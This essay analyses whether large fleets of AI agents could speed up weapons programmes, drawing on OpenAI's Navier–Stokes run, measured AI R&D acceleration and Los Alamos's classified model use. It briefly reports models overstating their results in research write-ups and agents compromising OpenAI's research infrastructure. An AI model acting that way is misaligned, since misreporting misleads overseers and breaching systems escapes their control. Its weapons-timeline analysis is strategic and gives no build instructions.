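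Three thousand agents, rather more than the whole staff of Los Alamos, would need only a tiny part of Colossus 2.

| Agents per chip | Chips needed | IT power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 130 kW | $5 million |
| 4 | 750 | 1.6 MW | $60 million |

The power and cost figures are based on Colossus 2's averages per chip. In the first case, the chips would fit in a single rack. In the second, they would cost less than a twentieth of what Los Alamos did ($74 million, or about $1.6 billion in today's money). By NVIDIA's figures, the older H200 chip can run only 1.4 agents, so 3,000 agents would need about 2,100 of them. Artificial Analysis notes that nobody had tuned the H200 system as carefully, so the real gap may be smaller.

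The owner of a small cluster would also need a model to run on it. The leading developers keep their best models on their own or rented machines, so anyone without their cooperation would have to use an open-weight model or steal a better one. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed models at hacking, which is a short delay for a programme lasting several years.

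If the hard part of a weapons programme were finding a few thousand tireless assistants, many universities and companies could already run such a programme. The size of Colossus 2 therefore matters less to the claim than it first seems. A very large site matters if making millions of attempts helps solve the problem, or if the best models need far more computing power per agent than current ones do.

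### How fast the numbers are changing

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall of 5 to 10 times a year for leading models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. At those rates, work that needs 750 chips today would need the equivalent of about 60 to 150 in a year.

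This applies only to work that models can already do. *The Price of Progress* also points out that much of the improvement in top scores came from models that cost more to run. The costs of a programme that always used the best available agents would not fall nearly as fast.

The supply of chips is also growing. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Capacity to run agents grew faster because newer chips have more of the memory and communication speed that agents need. Multiplying 13 by 4.6 would overstate the combined effect, since better chips are partly why costs fell.

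The next generation of hardware may continue the trend. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports early results in which its Vera Rubin system produced up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as the GB300. This is the manufacturer's best case, and outside reviewers had not yet checked it. But even a fourfold gain would take the middle estimate for Colossus 2 past 50 million agents without any more electricity.

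### Why more agents need not mean more progress

Researchers who work on the same problem repeat one another, and copies of one model are likely to do so more than people. Suppose a model has K different ideas about a problem, and each of n agents picks one at random. The expected number of different ideas is about

K(1 − e^(−n/K))

With K = 10,000, the first 10,000 agents would produce about 6,300 different ideas. A hundred thousand agents would produce practically all 10,000, and a million would add almost nothing. A real model would favour some ideas over others, as Claude Mythos 5.1 did when it kept returning to the same design, so repetition would start sooner. The project could reduce repetition by keeping a shared list of what the agents had tried and by giving them different starting points. New experimental results would also suggest new ideas, but discovery would then move only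 as fast as the experiments.

Copies also share their mistakes. If the errors of n agents have an average correlation of ρ, their combined judgement is worth that of only

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent advisers. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred agents are worth about nine advisers, and a million are worth ten. The million would agree with one another, which might make a wrong answer look well supported. Using models from several developers should lower ρ, as the small physics laboratory may have done by combining GPT-6 with Claude. But those models learned from much of the same published text. People have this problem too, and three official reviews overlooked the best use of Abelson's enrichment process.

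A very large group also has trouble reading its own results. If half a million agents each wrote a 500-token report every day, the reports would total 250 million tokens a day, 250 times the length of the longest sessions that Quilici and colleagues tested. Other agents could summarise the reports, but summaries tend to omit unexpected results. In 1944, an unexpected result from the first reactor-made plutonium changed the whole programme at Los Alamos.

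The hardest limit to remove is the wait to run experiments. OpenAI says computing power is one constraint on its research, and thinks it may matter more as others ease. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, projected that a leading company would use only 6 percent of its computing power to run AI research assistants. At that share, the middle estimate for Colossus 2 would fall below 2 million agents. A weapons programme would also need computing power for simulations, and its agents would have to wait for laboratories and test ranges.

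More agents can still improve the choice of what to test, but the gain grows very slowly. If the merit of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 ideas is about 3.2 standard deviations above average and the best of a million is about 4.9. A thousand times as many agents would therefore increase the best idea's lead over the average by about half, and this would help only if the agents could recognise that idea before it was tested.

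## The Navier–Stokes project

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that had been open for about 90 years. Roughly 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The run is the best public example of a large scientific project done entirely on computers. Software could check whether the answer was right, an advantage that most weapons research lacks.

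### What the agents proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and meteorologists use them to forecast the weather. Mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that the speed somewhere in the fluid grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official description allows four answers. Under A and B, every flow without an outside force stays smooth, while under C and D, some flow blows up when a smooth outside force acts on it.

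OpenAI's 166-page paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, proves C and D. In its construction, a smooth force stirs a fluid at rest into a vortex that becomes narrower and faster as blowup approaches. Whenever the time left falls 10,000-fold, the radius of the vortex's core shrinks about 100-fold, its volume shrinks roughly a million-fold, and its speed rises about 100-fold. Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the core's energy falls about 100-fold. The speed can therefore grow without limit while the energy stays finite.

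The hard part was keeping the force smooth. One can write down a flow that blows up and then calculate the force needed to sustain it, but that force will normally become infinite too. In OpenAI's vortex, this would happen in a ring around the core, where fast fluid meets calmer fluid. The proof adds tiny ripples to the ring. They grow by drawing energy from the larger flow, and the momentum they carry cancels the infinite part of the force.

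The result has no obvious practical use. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, whereas real fluids consist of molecules. A few days before the announcement, the UCLA mathematician Terence Tao wrote that an answer would not radically change how people model the weather or climate (Tao 2026).

### How a computer checked the proof

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs. A person or AI model rewrites an argument in Lean line by line, and the software accepts each line only if it follows logically from what came before. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean version of this proof. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the original problem, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, but that is much easier than reading 166 pages of argument.

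The check showed that the proof was correct but did not make it easy to understand. Two weeks later, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Mathematicians can wait for a better explanation, but engineers who built a device from an equally opaque design would have trouble working out why it failed.

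### How OpenAI organised the work

Nearly everything public about the run comes from OpenAI itself, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They had been training a new model for only four days. It was much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and they set it to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. Its agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups of various sizes and could communicate only within their group.

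Staff gave different groups different versions of each problem, so some tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth while others tried to prove that they can blow up. Staff also assigned easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion). In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents proved that an Euler flow can blow up with no outside force.

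OpenAI's staff then decided Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the large problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler result, and switched them to a better-trained version of the model when one became available. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

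The agents did the mathematics, but people chose the problems, divided up the approaches and decided where to concentrate effort. Groves made similar decisions about methods of producing fissile material, though he was slow to learn about Abelson's. OpenAI did not explain how the 10,000 agents divided the work among themselves, or how many employees directed them.

It is also unclear whether the project needed 10,000 agents. The Euler group used about 5,000 agent-hours, or two and a half working years, to settle a different well-known problem. Nobody has reported giving Navier–Stokes to a group of that size with the same starting material.

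### How much labour it was

If 10,000 agents ran for all 88 hours, they worked 880,000 agent-hours, which is 440 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. This figure is unreliable because the agents may not all have run the whole time, and an hour of an agent's work may not be worth an hour of a person's.

OpenAI estimates that roughly 10,000 agents ran at once in the successful group, but staff moved agents to the problem partway through. If the group reached full size only after 50 hours, it ran at that size for the remaining 38, which gives 380,000 agent-hours, or 190 working years. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. That is 41 tokens a second per agent over the full 88 hours, or 95 over the last 38, and both speeds are plausible.

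The value of an agent-hour is even less certain. At about three-quarters of a word per token, the agents wrote nearly 100 billion words, which would take one person more than 3,000 working years to read. But most of that text presumably came from failed attempts.

Results are a better measure, but they conflict. If just five mathematicians at a time had worked on the problem since 1934, they would have spent over 450 person-years on it without success, so the agents' hours look more valuable than human ones. However, two mathematicians using AI reached a closely related result in about a year, which makes the agents' hours look much less valuable. The run therefore gives no reliable figure for q, the quality of an agent's work relative to a person's, even for mathematics.

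OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, and the programmer Willison calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that these would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The share for Navier–Stokes would be $6.5 million, or about $15,000 for each of the 440 nominal years. Even at four agents per chip, the run would have needed less than 0.5% of Colossus 2, though the new model may need more computing power than that assumes.

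### Who supplied the central idea

Shortly before midnight on 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released closely related results that he had worked on privately with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They proved that an Euler flow can blow up under a smooth outside force. They used both Claude and Codex, and made their breakthrough on 15 August after almost a year of work.

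Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the problem after hearing about this progress. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that he and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex. When Buckmaster heard that OpenAI's proof also used a smooth outside force, he considered this "a bright red flag", because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on his and Alpöge's Codex sessions and says he got no answer. He says he does not know whether OpenAI used their data and is not accusing anyone.

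OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted the effort and that the rumour turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. In its announcement, it said it was unlikely but not impossible that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve the models. OpenAI also says that the proofs differ significantly. Its agents proved the Euler result without an outside force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not done at the time, so the agents could not simply have copied that part.

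Outsiders cannot settle this. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* that nobody can properly audit where a closed model's ideas came from. Lean does not help either because, as the mathematician Olga Holtz notes in a quote in Torres (2026), *No. 025*, a formal check cannot establish who deserves the credit.

But even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, its agents had earlier work to build on. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had spent years developing a way to make fluids blow up under an outside force. They build a flow in layers, each on a finer scale than the last. As Tao (2026) describes it, the larger motions amplify the smaller ones until the smaller ones dominate. By 2023 the pair had made a version of the Euler equations blow up, but only with a force that was not smooth. Quanta Magazine reports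 that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on the pair's work. The ripples in OpenAI's proof, which grow by drawing on the larger flow, look similar. An early version of OpenAI's paper lists sixteen earlier works but none by Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. Popular AI, writing five days after the announcement, describes a version that does mention them.

Most likely, people supplied the general strategy and the agents found a very difficult missing step. That ability would still be valuable in a weapons programme. In July 1944, for example, Los Alamos already had the idea of implosion but needed to make it work. The run is weaker evidence that agents could open up a new line of research, as the discovery of fission did.

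### What a small team did afterwards

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that Navier–Stokes flows can blow up with no outside force. This also answered a complaint about OpenAI's result, which used a force. The official problem allows one, but Scientific American had predicted that some mathematicians would see it as a loophole. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says the new proof follows one of the routes experts had expected to work. Buckmaster and Alpöge used a computer to build an approximate solution that nearly repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. They also published a readable proof for the Euler equations without a force, written with Matei Coiculescu. Both results have Lean versions.

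Two people with AI had therefore matched OpenAI's run, and arguably surpassed it, within eleven weeks. Tao describes their use of AI as heavy, and the number of agents is not public. He also reports that Alpöge used an unreleased AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, an even more famous problem about prime numbers. These results are good evidence that a project of this kind needs very few people, but poor evidence about how much computing it needs.

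### How far the example applies to weapons

Mathematics suits a datacenter unusually well. A proof needs no materials, and Lean can check it with little compute. When a proof fails, Lean identifies the exact line, and everything needed to repair it is already on the computer, whereas a failed experiment usually leaves a few measurements and several possible explanations. Thinking and checking took up all 105 hours of the Navier–Stokes project, so f was 1 in the speed-up formula used for the Manhattan Project.

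Parts of a weapons programme resemble this, but others do not.

| Work | How to check it | Physical materials | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Proof checker | None | Complete |
| Codebreaking and finding software flaws | Try it on a copy of the system | Computers only | Nearly complete |
| Schedules, supply plans and engineering drawings | Software finds contradictions but not false assumptions | None | Partial |
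| Design by simulation | Quick, but reliable only where past tests have confirmed the software | None once the test data exist | Partial |
| Behaviour of a new material or organism | Experiment | Samples and a laboratory | Slow and often unclear |
| Running a production plant | Build it and operate it | A great deal | Slow and often unclear |

Simulation is the most misleading case because, from inside a datacenter, it looks like mathematics. Lean could confirm that a program solves its equations correctly, but not that the equations describe plutonium, whose behaviour Los Alamos had to measure. A large search makes this problem worse, because some of the millions of simulated designs will score well only through an error in the software. The outside force in OpenAI's proof shows how a search can satisfy a problem's wording in a way some people think misses the point. The result there was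 a less interesting theorem than they wanted, but a weapons programme misled in this way would build something that did not work.

AI may still make more kinds of work easy to check. Writing a long proof in Lean used to be so laborious that mathematicians rarely did it, but GPT-6 Astra wrote one in less than a day. Agents could also check control software or look for errors in thousands of drawings. This would help most with problems that are already in the code or drawings.

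OpenAI also had the advantage of choosing its problem. It tried all the open Millennium problems and moved its agents to the one that seemed most likely to be solved. It used more than half of the tokens on other problems. A nuclear programme cannot choose its problems this way, because it fails if any essential step fails. A government that wanted any kind of military advantage could work more like OpenAI, by trying many possible weapons and pursuing whichever one posed problems its agents could solve and check.

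## How far AI companies have automated their own research

AI companies use their own agents to build better AI, and some now publish figures on how well this works. This work is the closest measured example of AI doing experimental research inside a datacenter. AI researchers, like weapons designers, have to try something, interpret an ambiguous result and decide what to do next. The AI researchers' job is easier in one respect, because their experiments run on computer chips and need no special materials, factories or test range.

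Even in these favourable conditions, the best available estimate is that one leading company has roughly doubled its rate of progress, mostly because of AI. Agents now complete a large share of well-defined tasks, but they did badly in two tests that required them to work out their own approach.

### OpenAI's figures for unaided work

In November 2026 OpenAI reported how often agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46 percent without human help in October, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent over the same period. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves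 models to users.

These figures come from everyday work at the company, not a standard test. OpenAI described its method in September. An AI agent examined records of researchers' sessions and classified each task as a success or a failure. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have taken and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

Leaving out uncertain cases probably favours work that is easy to judge. It is usually clear whether an agent has fixed a crashed program, but much less clear whether it has proposed a good research idea. The mix of tasks also changed during the year. Researchers gave agents harder and longer work, so the real improvement would be larger than the measured one. They presumably also learned which tasks agents do well, which would have the opposite effect. OpenAI would need to repeat a fixed set of tasks to separate the two effects.

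A long project consists of many such tasks that depend on one another. If a project has ten tasks, each with a 46 percent chance of success, and nobody corrects the errors, it will succeed about once in 2,400 attempts. If each task has a 79 percent chance, the project will succeed about once in eleven attempts. If a reliable check let the agent retry each failed task, and failures happened at random, a task with a 46 percent chance of success would need about two attempts on average. But some tasks are presumably beyond current agents however often they try.

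OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty tasks involved in developing AI. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' text. That measure could understate the agents' influence, since a decision that redirects a year's work may take one sentence. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to expand or stop a project.

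### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Success on individual tasks does not show that a company is progressing faster overall. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tried to measure this at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

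METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

Most of the published evidence comes from an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have risen on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

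METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The rest of METR's reasoning is largely secret. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The index alone can suggest that progress has sped up, but it cannot identify AI as the cause, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement for that.

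There are some reasons to trust METR's estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the METR team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Anthropic's private estimates were also close to METR's. In a document it made public in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

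The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

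### How much research labour a doubling requires

If AI has doubled Anthropic's progress, it must have increased the output of research labour by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Models improve partly because companies use more chips to train them and partly because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress has doubled from two units to four and chips still contribute one, better methods must now contribute three, which means methods are improving three times as fast as before.

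Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, so that the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Tripling that rate would then require nine times as much labour. In general, if g is the speed-up in finding methods and a is the importance of labour on a scale from 0 to 1, the increase in labour, L, is

L = g^(1/a)

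With g = 3, L is nearly 40 if a = 0.3, 9 if a = 0.5, and about 5 if a = 0.7. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for g, which gives 4 to 9 for L when a = 0.5. She then raises her estimate to about 10 because researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. She stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12 times, which Cotra calls surprisingly close. But this is weak support. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and wording, and noted that people struggle to estimate how much AI speeds them up.

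Cotra uses a tenfold increase in labour to mean the same number of researchers thinking ten times as fast. This is worth more than ten times as many researchers, because a large team loses time to coordination. In the speed-up formula used for the Manhattan Project, s is therefore 10. For methods to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, thinking would have to take up about two-thirds to three-quarters of the work (f), and experiments the rest. Thinking was perhaps a quarter of the work in the wartime bomb project, so the same agents would have made it only about 1.3 times as fast.

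### Google's different answer

In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of Google's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. The company's new Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

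In an interview published on 29 November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing abilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not go as far as saying that the process runs without people.

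The October and November statements can both be true. If better methods become harder to find each year, a company may need a lot of help from AI just to maintain its old pace, so AI could be a major factor in progress without speeding it up. Frequent releases also do not necessarily mean that models are improving faster, because agents that test and debug software could help a company release four versions in five weeks even if its best model stayed on the old trend. It is also possible that the pace of progress changed in the autumn, or that Kavukcuoglu was promoting new products.

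The disagreement between Google's October report and METR may come partly from what each of them counted:

- METR's index included models that Anthropic had not released. With public models alone, as Mowshowitz points out, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate.
- A recent speed-up is hard to see in a long average. If a company's pace doubled only in the last four months of a year, its total for the year would rise by just a third.
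- The companies used different indexes and may have chosen different starting dates. METR's own range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much such choices can matter.

Tests also become less informative as models approach perfect scores. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

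The amount of code that AI writes might overstate progress, for several reasons that METR (2026) gave in a July analysis of Anthropic's code output. AI code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same thing. Agents may also write a lot of low-stakes code that nobody would have bothered to write before, and that is worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as ordinary code. For similar reasons, a survey that METR (2026) described in May asked people separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work.

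Google and Anthropic may also differ in how much research they give to agents. A speed-up of between 1.4 and 2 times at Anthropic fits most of the public evidence. If the two companies do differ, Google's figures are a reason not to assume that every company with excellent models benefits as much. A weapons ministry using AI for the first time might benefit less than either.

### Two tests that agents failed

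Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October, tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed. The first two models had not seen the human method. They ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the problem, even though they already knew of the method.

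These agents failed even though the problem came with a score they could use to measure their progress. But their budget was small. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes, perhaps a thousand times as much, and a search on that scale might have found a better method here too.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the other test, which had no such score. Researchers with two unpublished AI papers supplied the main question from each. Agents were given these questions, thousands of dollars of computing and six days to write their own papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers reviewed the two resulting papers and clearly rejected both.

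Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours reading records of the agents' work to find out why. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly abandoned them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They used an AI reviewer, which identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents usually responded by adding a caveat to the paper. They also finished with hours to spare and more than half of their budget for AI use unspent, although the researchers had encouraged them to use it.

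Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will automate research soon, and say they recruited collaborators with other views. Some of the collaborators think the agents lacked creativity, while others think the agents got stuck on their first plan. Better software for managing the agents might fix the second problem without a better model.

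Both tests used models from the summer of 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have since appeared. However, the agents' uneven performance is what AI researchers expected. Those interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Agents have since improved at both, but they still seem to be much better at engineering.

### A programme that must choose its own direction

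A weapons programme has to make several major decisions on poor evidence, and a wrong one can delay it by years. Los Alamos faced such a decision in July 1944, when Oppenheimer abandoned the plutonium gun design for implosion. The agents in the Kirgis study would have handled that decision badly, because they tended to respond to bad news by adding a caveat and carrying on.

The easiest solution is to let people choose the direction of the research. OpenAI works this way, and its staff also directed the Navier–Stokes agents. A government could keep perhaps a few dozen experienced scientists to set priorities and use agents for most of the remaining cognitive work. That would still be far fewer people than worked at wartime Los Alamos. This approach would be less help to a small group or an isolated state with nobody who has run such a programme, which is where a datacenter would make the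 most difference.

Better models might also learn to make these choices. AI companies are well placed to teach them, because they have records of thousands of experiments and can run new ones in days. A model can propose a change, test it and learn from the result. Weapons programmes provide far fewer lessons, because there have been only a handful, most of their records are secret, and it may take years to discover that a plant was the wrong kind. An agent with excellent judgement about training AI might therefore have poor judgement about enriching uranium. But good habits, such as testing an idea properly before abandoning it, should help in any field.

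AI researchers also have trouble controlling agents. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the system used for training, then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted GPT-6 Astra because of the model's possible hacking ability, and computing for experiments on models of that class fell by 59 percent the following week. Researchers moved most of that computing to other models, so total use hardly changed. A weapons laboratory would probably need even stricter controls, and might have no comparable model to switch to.

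### When AI might be able to do the research

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, still under human supervision.

Other forecasts are earlier. Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it could be one to two years away, meaning 2027 or the start of 2028. Benjamin Todd, a writer quoted by Mowshowitz, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Cotra finds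 that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within about a year.

These forecasts are not independent, because Todd and Cotra both rely on evidence from Anthropic, which Amodei runs. Cotra's extrapolation also assumes that nothing slows the process down. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible obstacles from the published version. Companies might also choose to go more slowly. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

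Past forecasts have mostly been too cautious. In a 2023 survey, almost 3,000 AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) predicted that AI would make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Ten months later, OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

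In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Professional forecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

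This record is a good reason to take OpenAI's 2028 target seriously, but it may not apply equally to every ability. FrontierMath problems have answers that are easy to check, and progress has been quickest on such work. Forecasters also underestimated revenue growth, so their error was not limited to tests. But nobody has a comparable record of forecasts about scientific judgement, which agents lacked in the Kirgis study. It seems likely that AI will be able to do most research tasks by 2028, but less clear that by then it could run a research programme for years without experienced people to direct it.

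The public may not know when that point comes. In August, Anthropic told its outside evaluators that its speed-up might exceed a factor of two, while telling everyone else that it had not reached that level. A company or government with a stronger private model could use it for months before outsiders knew it existed.

### When a weapon could exist

OpenAI's March 2028 target is for an automated researcher that works on AI, so meeting it would not mean a new weapon that month. The system would still need data about weapons, much of it secret, and somebody would have to build and test whatever it designed.

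If a government with no nuclear programme waited until March 2028 to start and then matched the wartime American effort, it would take 31 months to reach a first test. The 1.3-fold speed-up estimated earlier would cut that to about 24 months, putting the test in March 2030. Few governments could match that effort, so the real date would probably be later.

A government could also start building its plants now. If it began in December 2026 and the plants took the same 24 months, it would have its material in December 2028. An automated researcher that arrived in March 2028 would have nine months to finish the design, and one that arrived a year earlier would not bring the test forward. The government would hardly need AI for a simple bomb design, since three young physicists produced one in the 1960s. The arrival date of automated research would affect the schedule mainly if AI could make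 the plants quicker to build or start up.

The delay should be shorter for a biological weapon, which needs no fissile material, and could be only days or weeks for a cyberattack.

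## Los Alamos today and its plan for an AI research datacenter

Los Alamos National Laboratory has much of what an AI company would lack if it tried to develop a weapon, including secret test data, experienced designers and places to run experiments. Since 2025 it has also had an OpenAI model on Venado, a classified supercomputer. This combination is the closest thing to a real trial of the research claim, and three of the laboratory's researchers have proposed a far larger version. The laboratory's public results so far show AI speeding up some engineering but don't include a new weapon.

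### What the models do on Venado

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with an armed escort and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3 (the numbers that make up the trained model), according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. By late August the laboratory was running o3 on a classified network. Scientists from Livermore and Sandia, the other two American nuclear weapons laboratories, can use it too.

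In its announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed studies of how plutonium ages and work on safeguards against biological threats. Teresa Robbins, then acting head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, mentioned analysing diagnostic data, designing better experiments and running facilities more efficiently. Most of this work supports the existing arsenal.

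Joshua Keating, who visited for Vox in January 2026, reported that staff use the model from their desks much as other people use ChatGPT, and that researchers increasingly ask AI to suggest new compounds or materials to test. Mike Lang, director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, hoped AI might help find an explosive that is safer to handle, or weapon parts that are cheaper and easier to make. Gary Grider, who runs the computing centre, was surprised how quickly people came to depend on the model.

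Keating's evidence comes mostly from interviews. Officials did not let him query the model, and he reports no measurement of the time it saves. The article discloses that Vox Media has a partnership agreement with OpenAI. Readers could also mistakenly credit a language model with the achievements of older software. Grider told Keating that scientists can give a simulated weapon a fault and "blow it up 1000 different ways", but weapons laboratories were running simulations long before chatbots existed.

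Venado has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, less than 0.5% of the number at Colossus 2. If each chip could run 1.4 agents, NVIDIA's figure for the similar H200, Venado could run about 3,600 at once. That is more than the entire staff of wartime Los Alamos, though three laboratories share Venado and also need it for simulations. NNSA (2026) expects two successors, Mission and Vision, to be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028. Their processors will support both agents and simulations.

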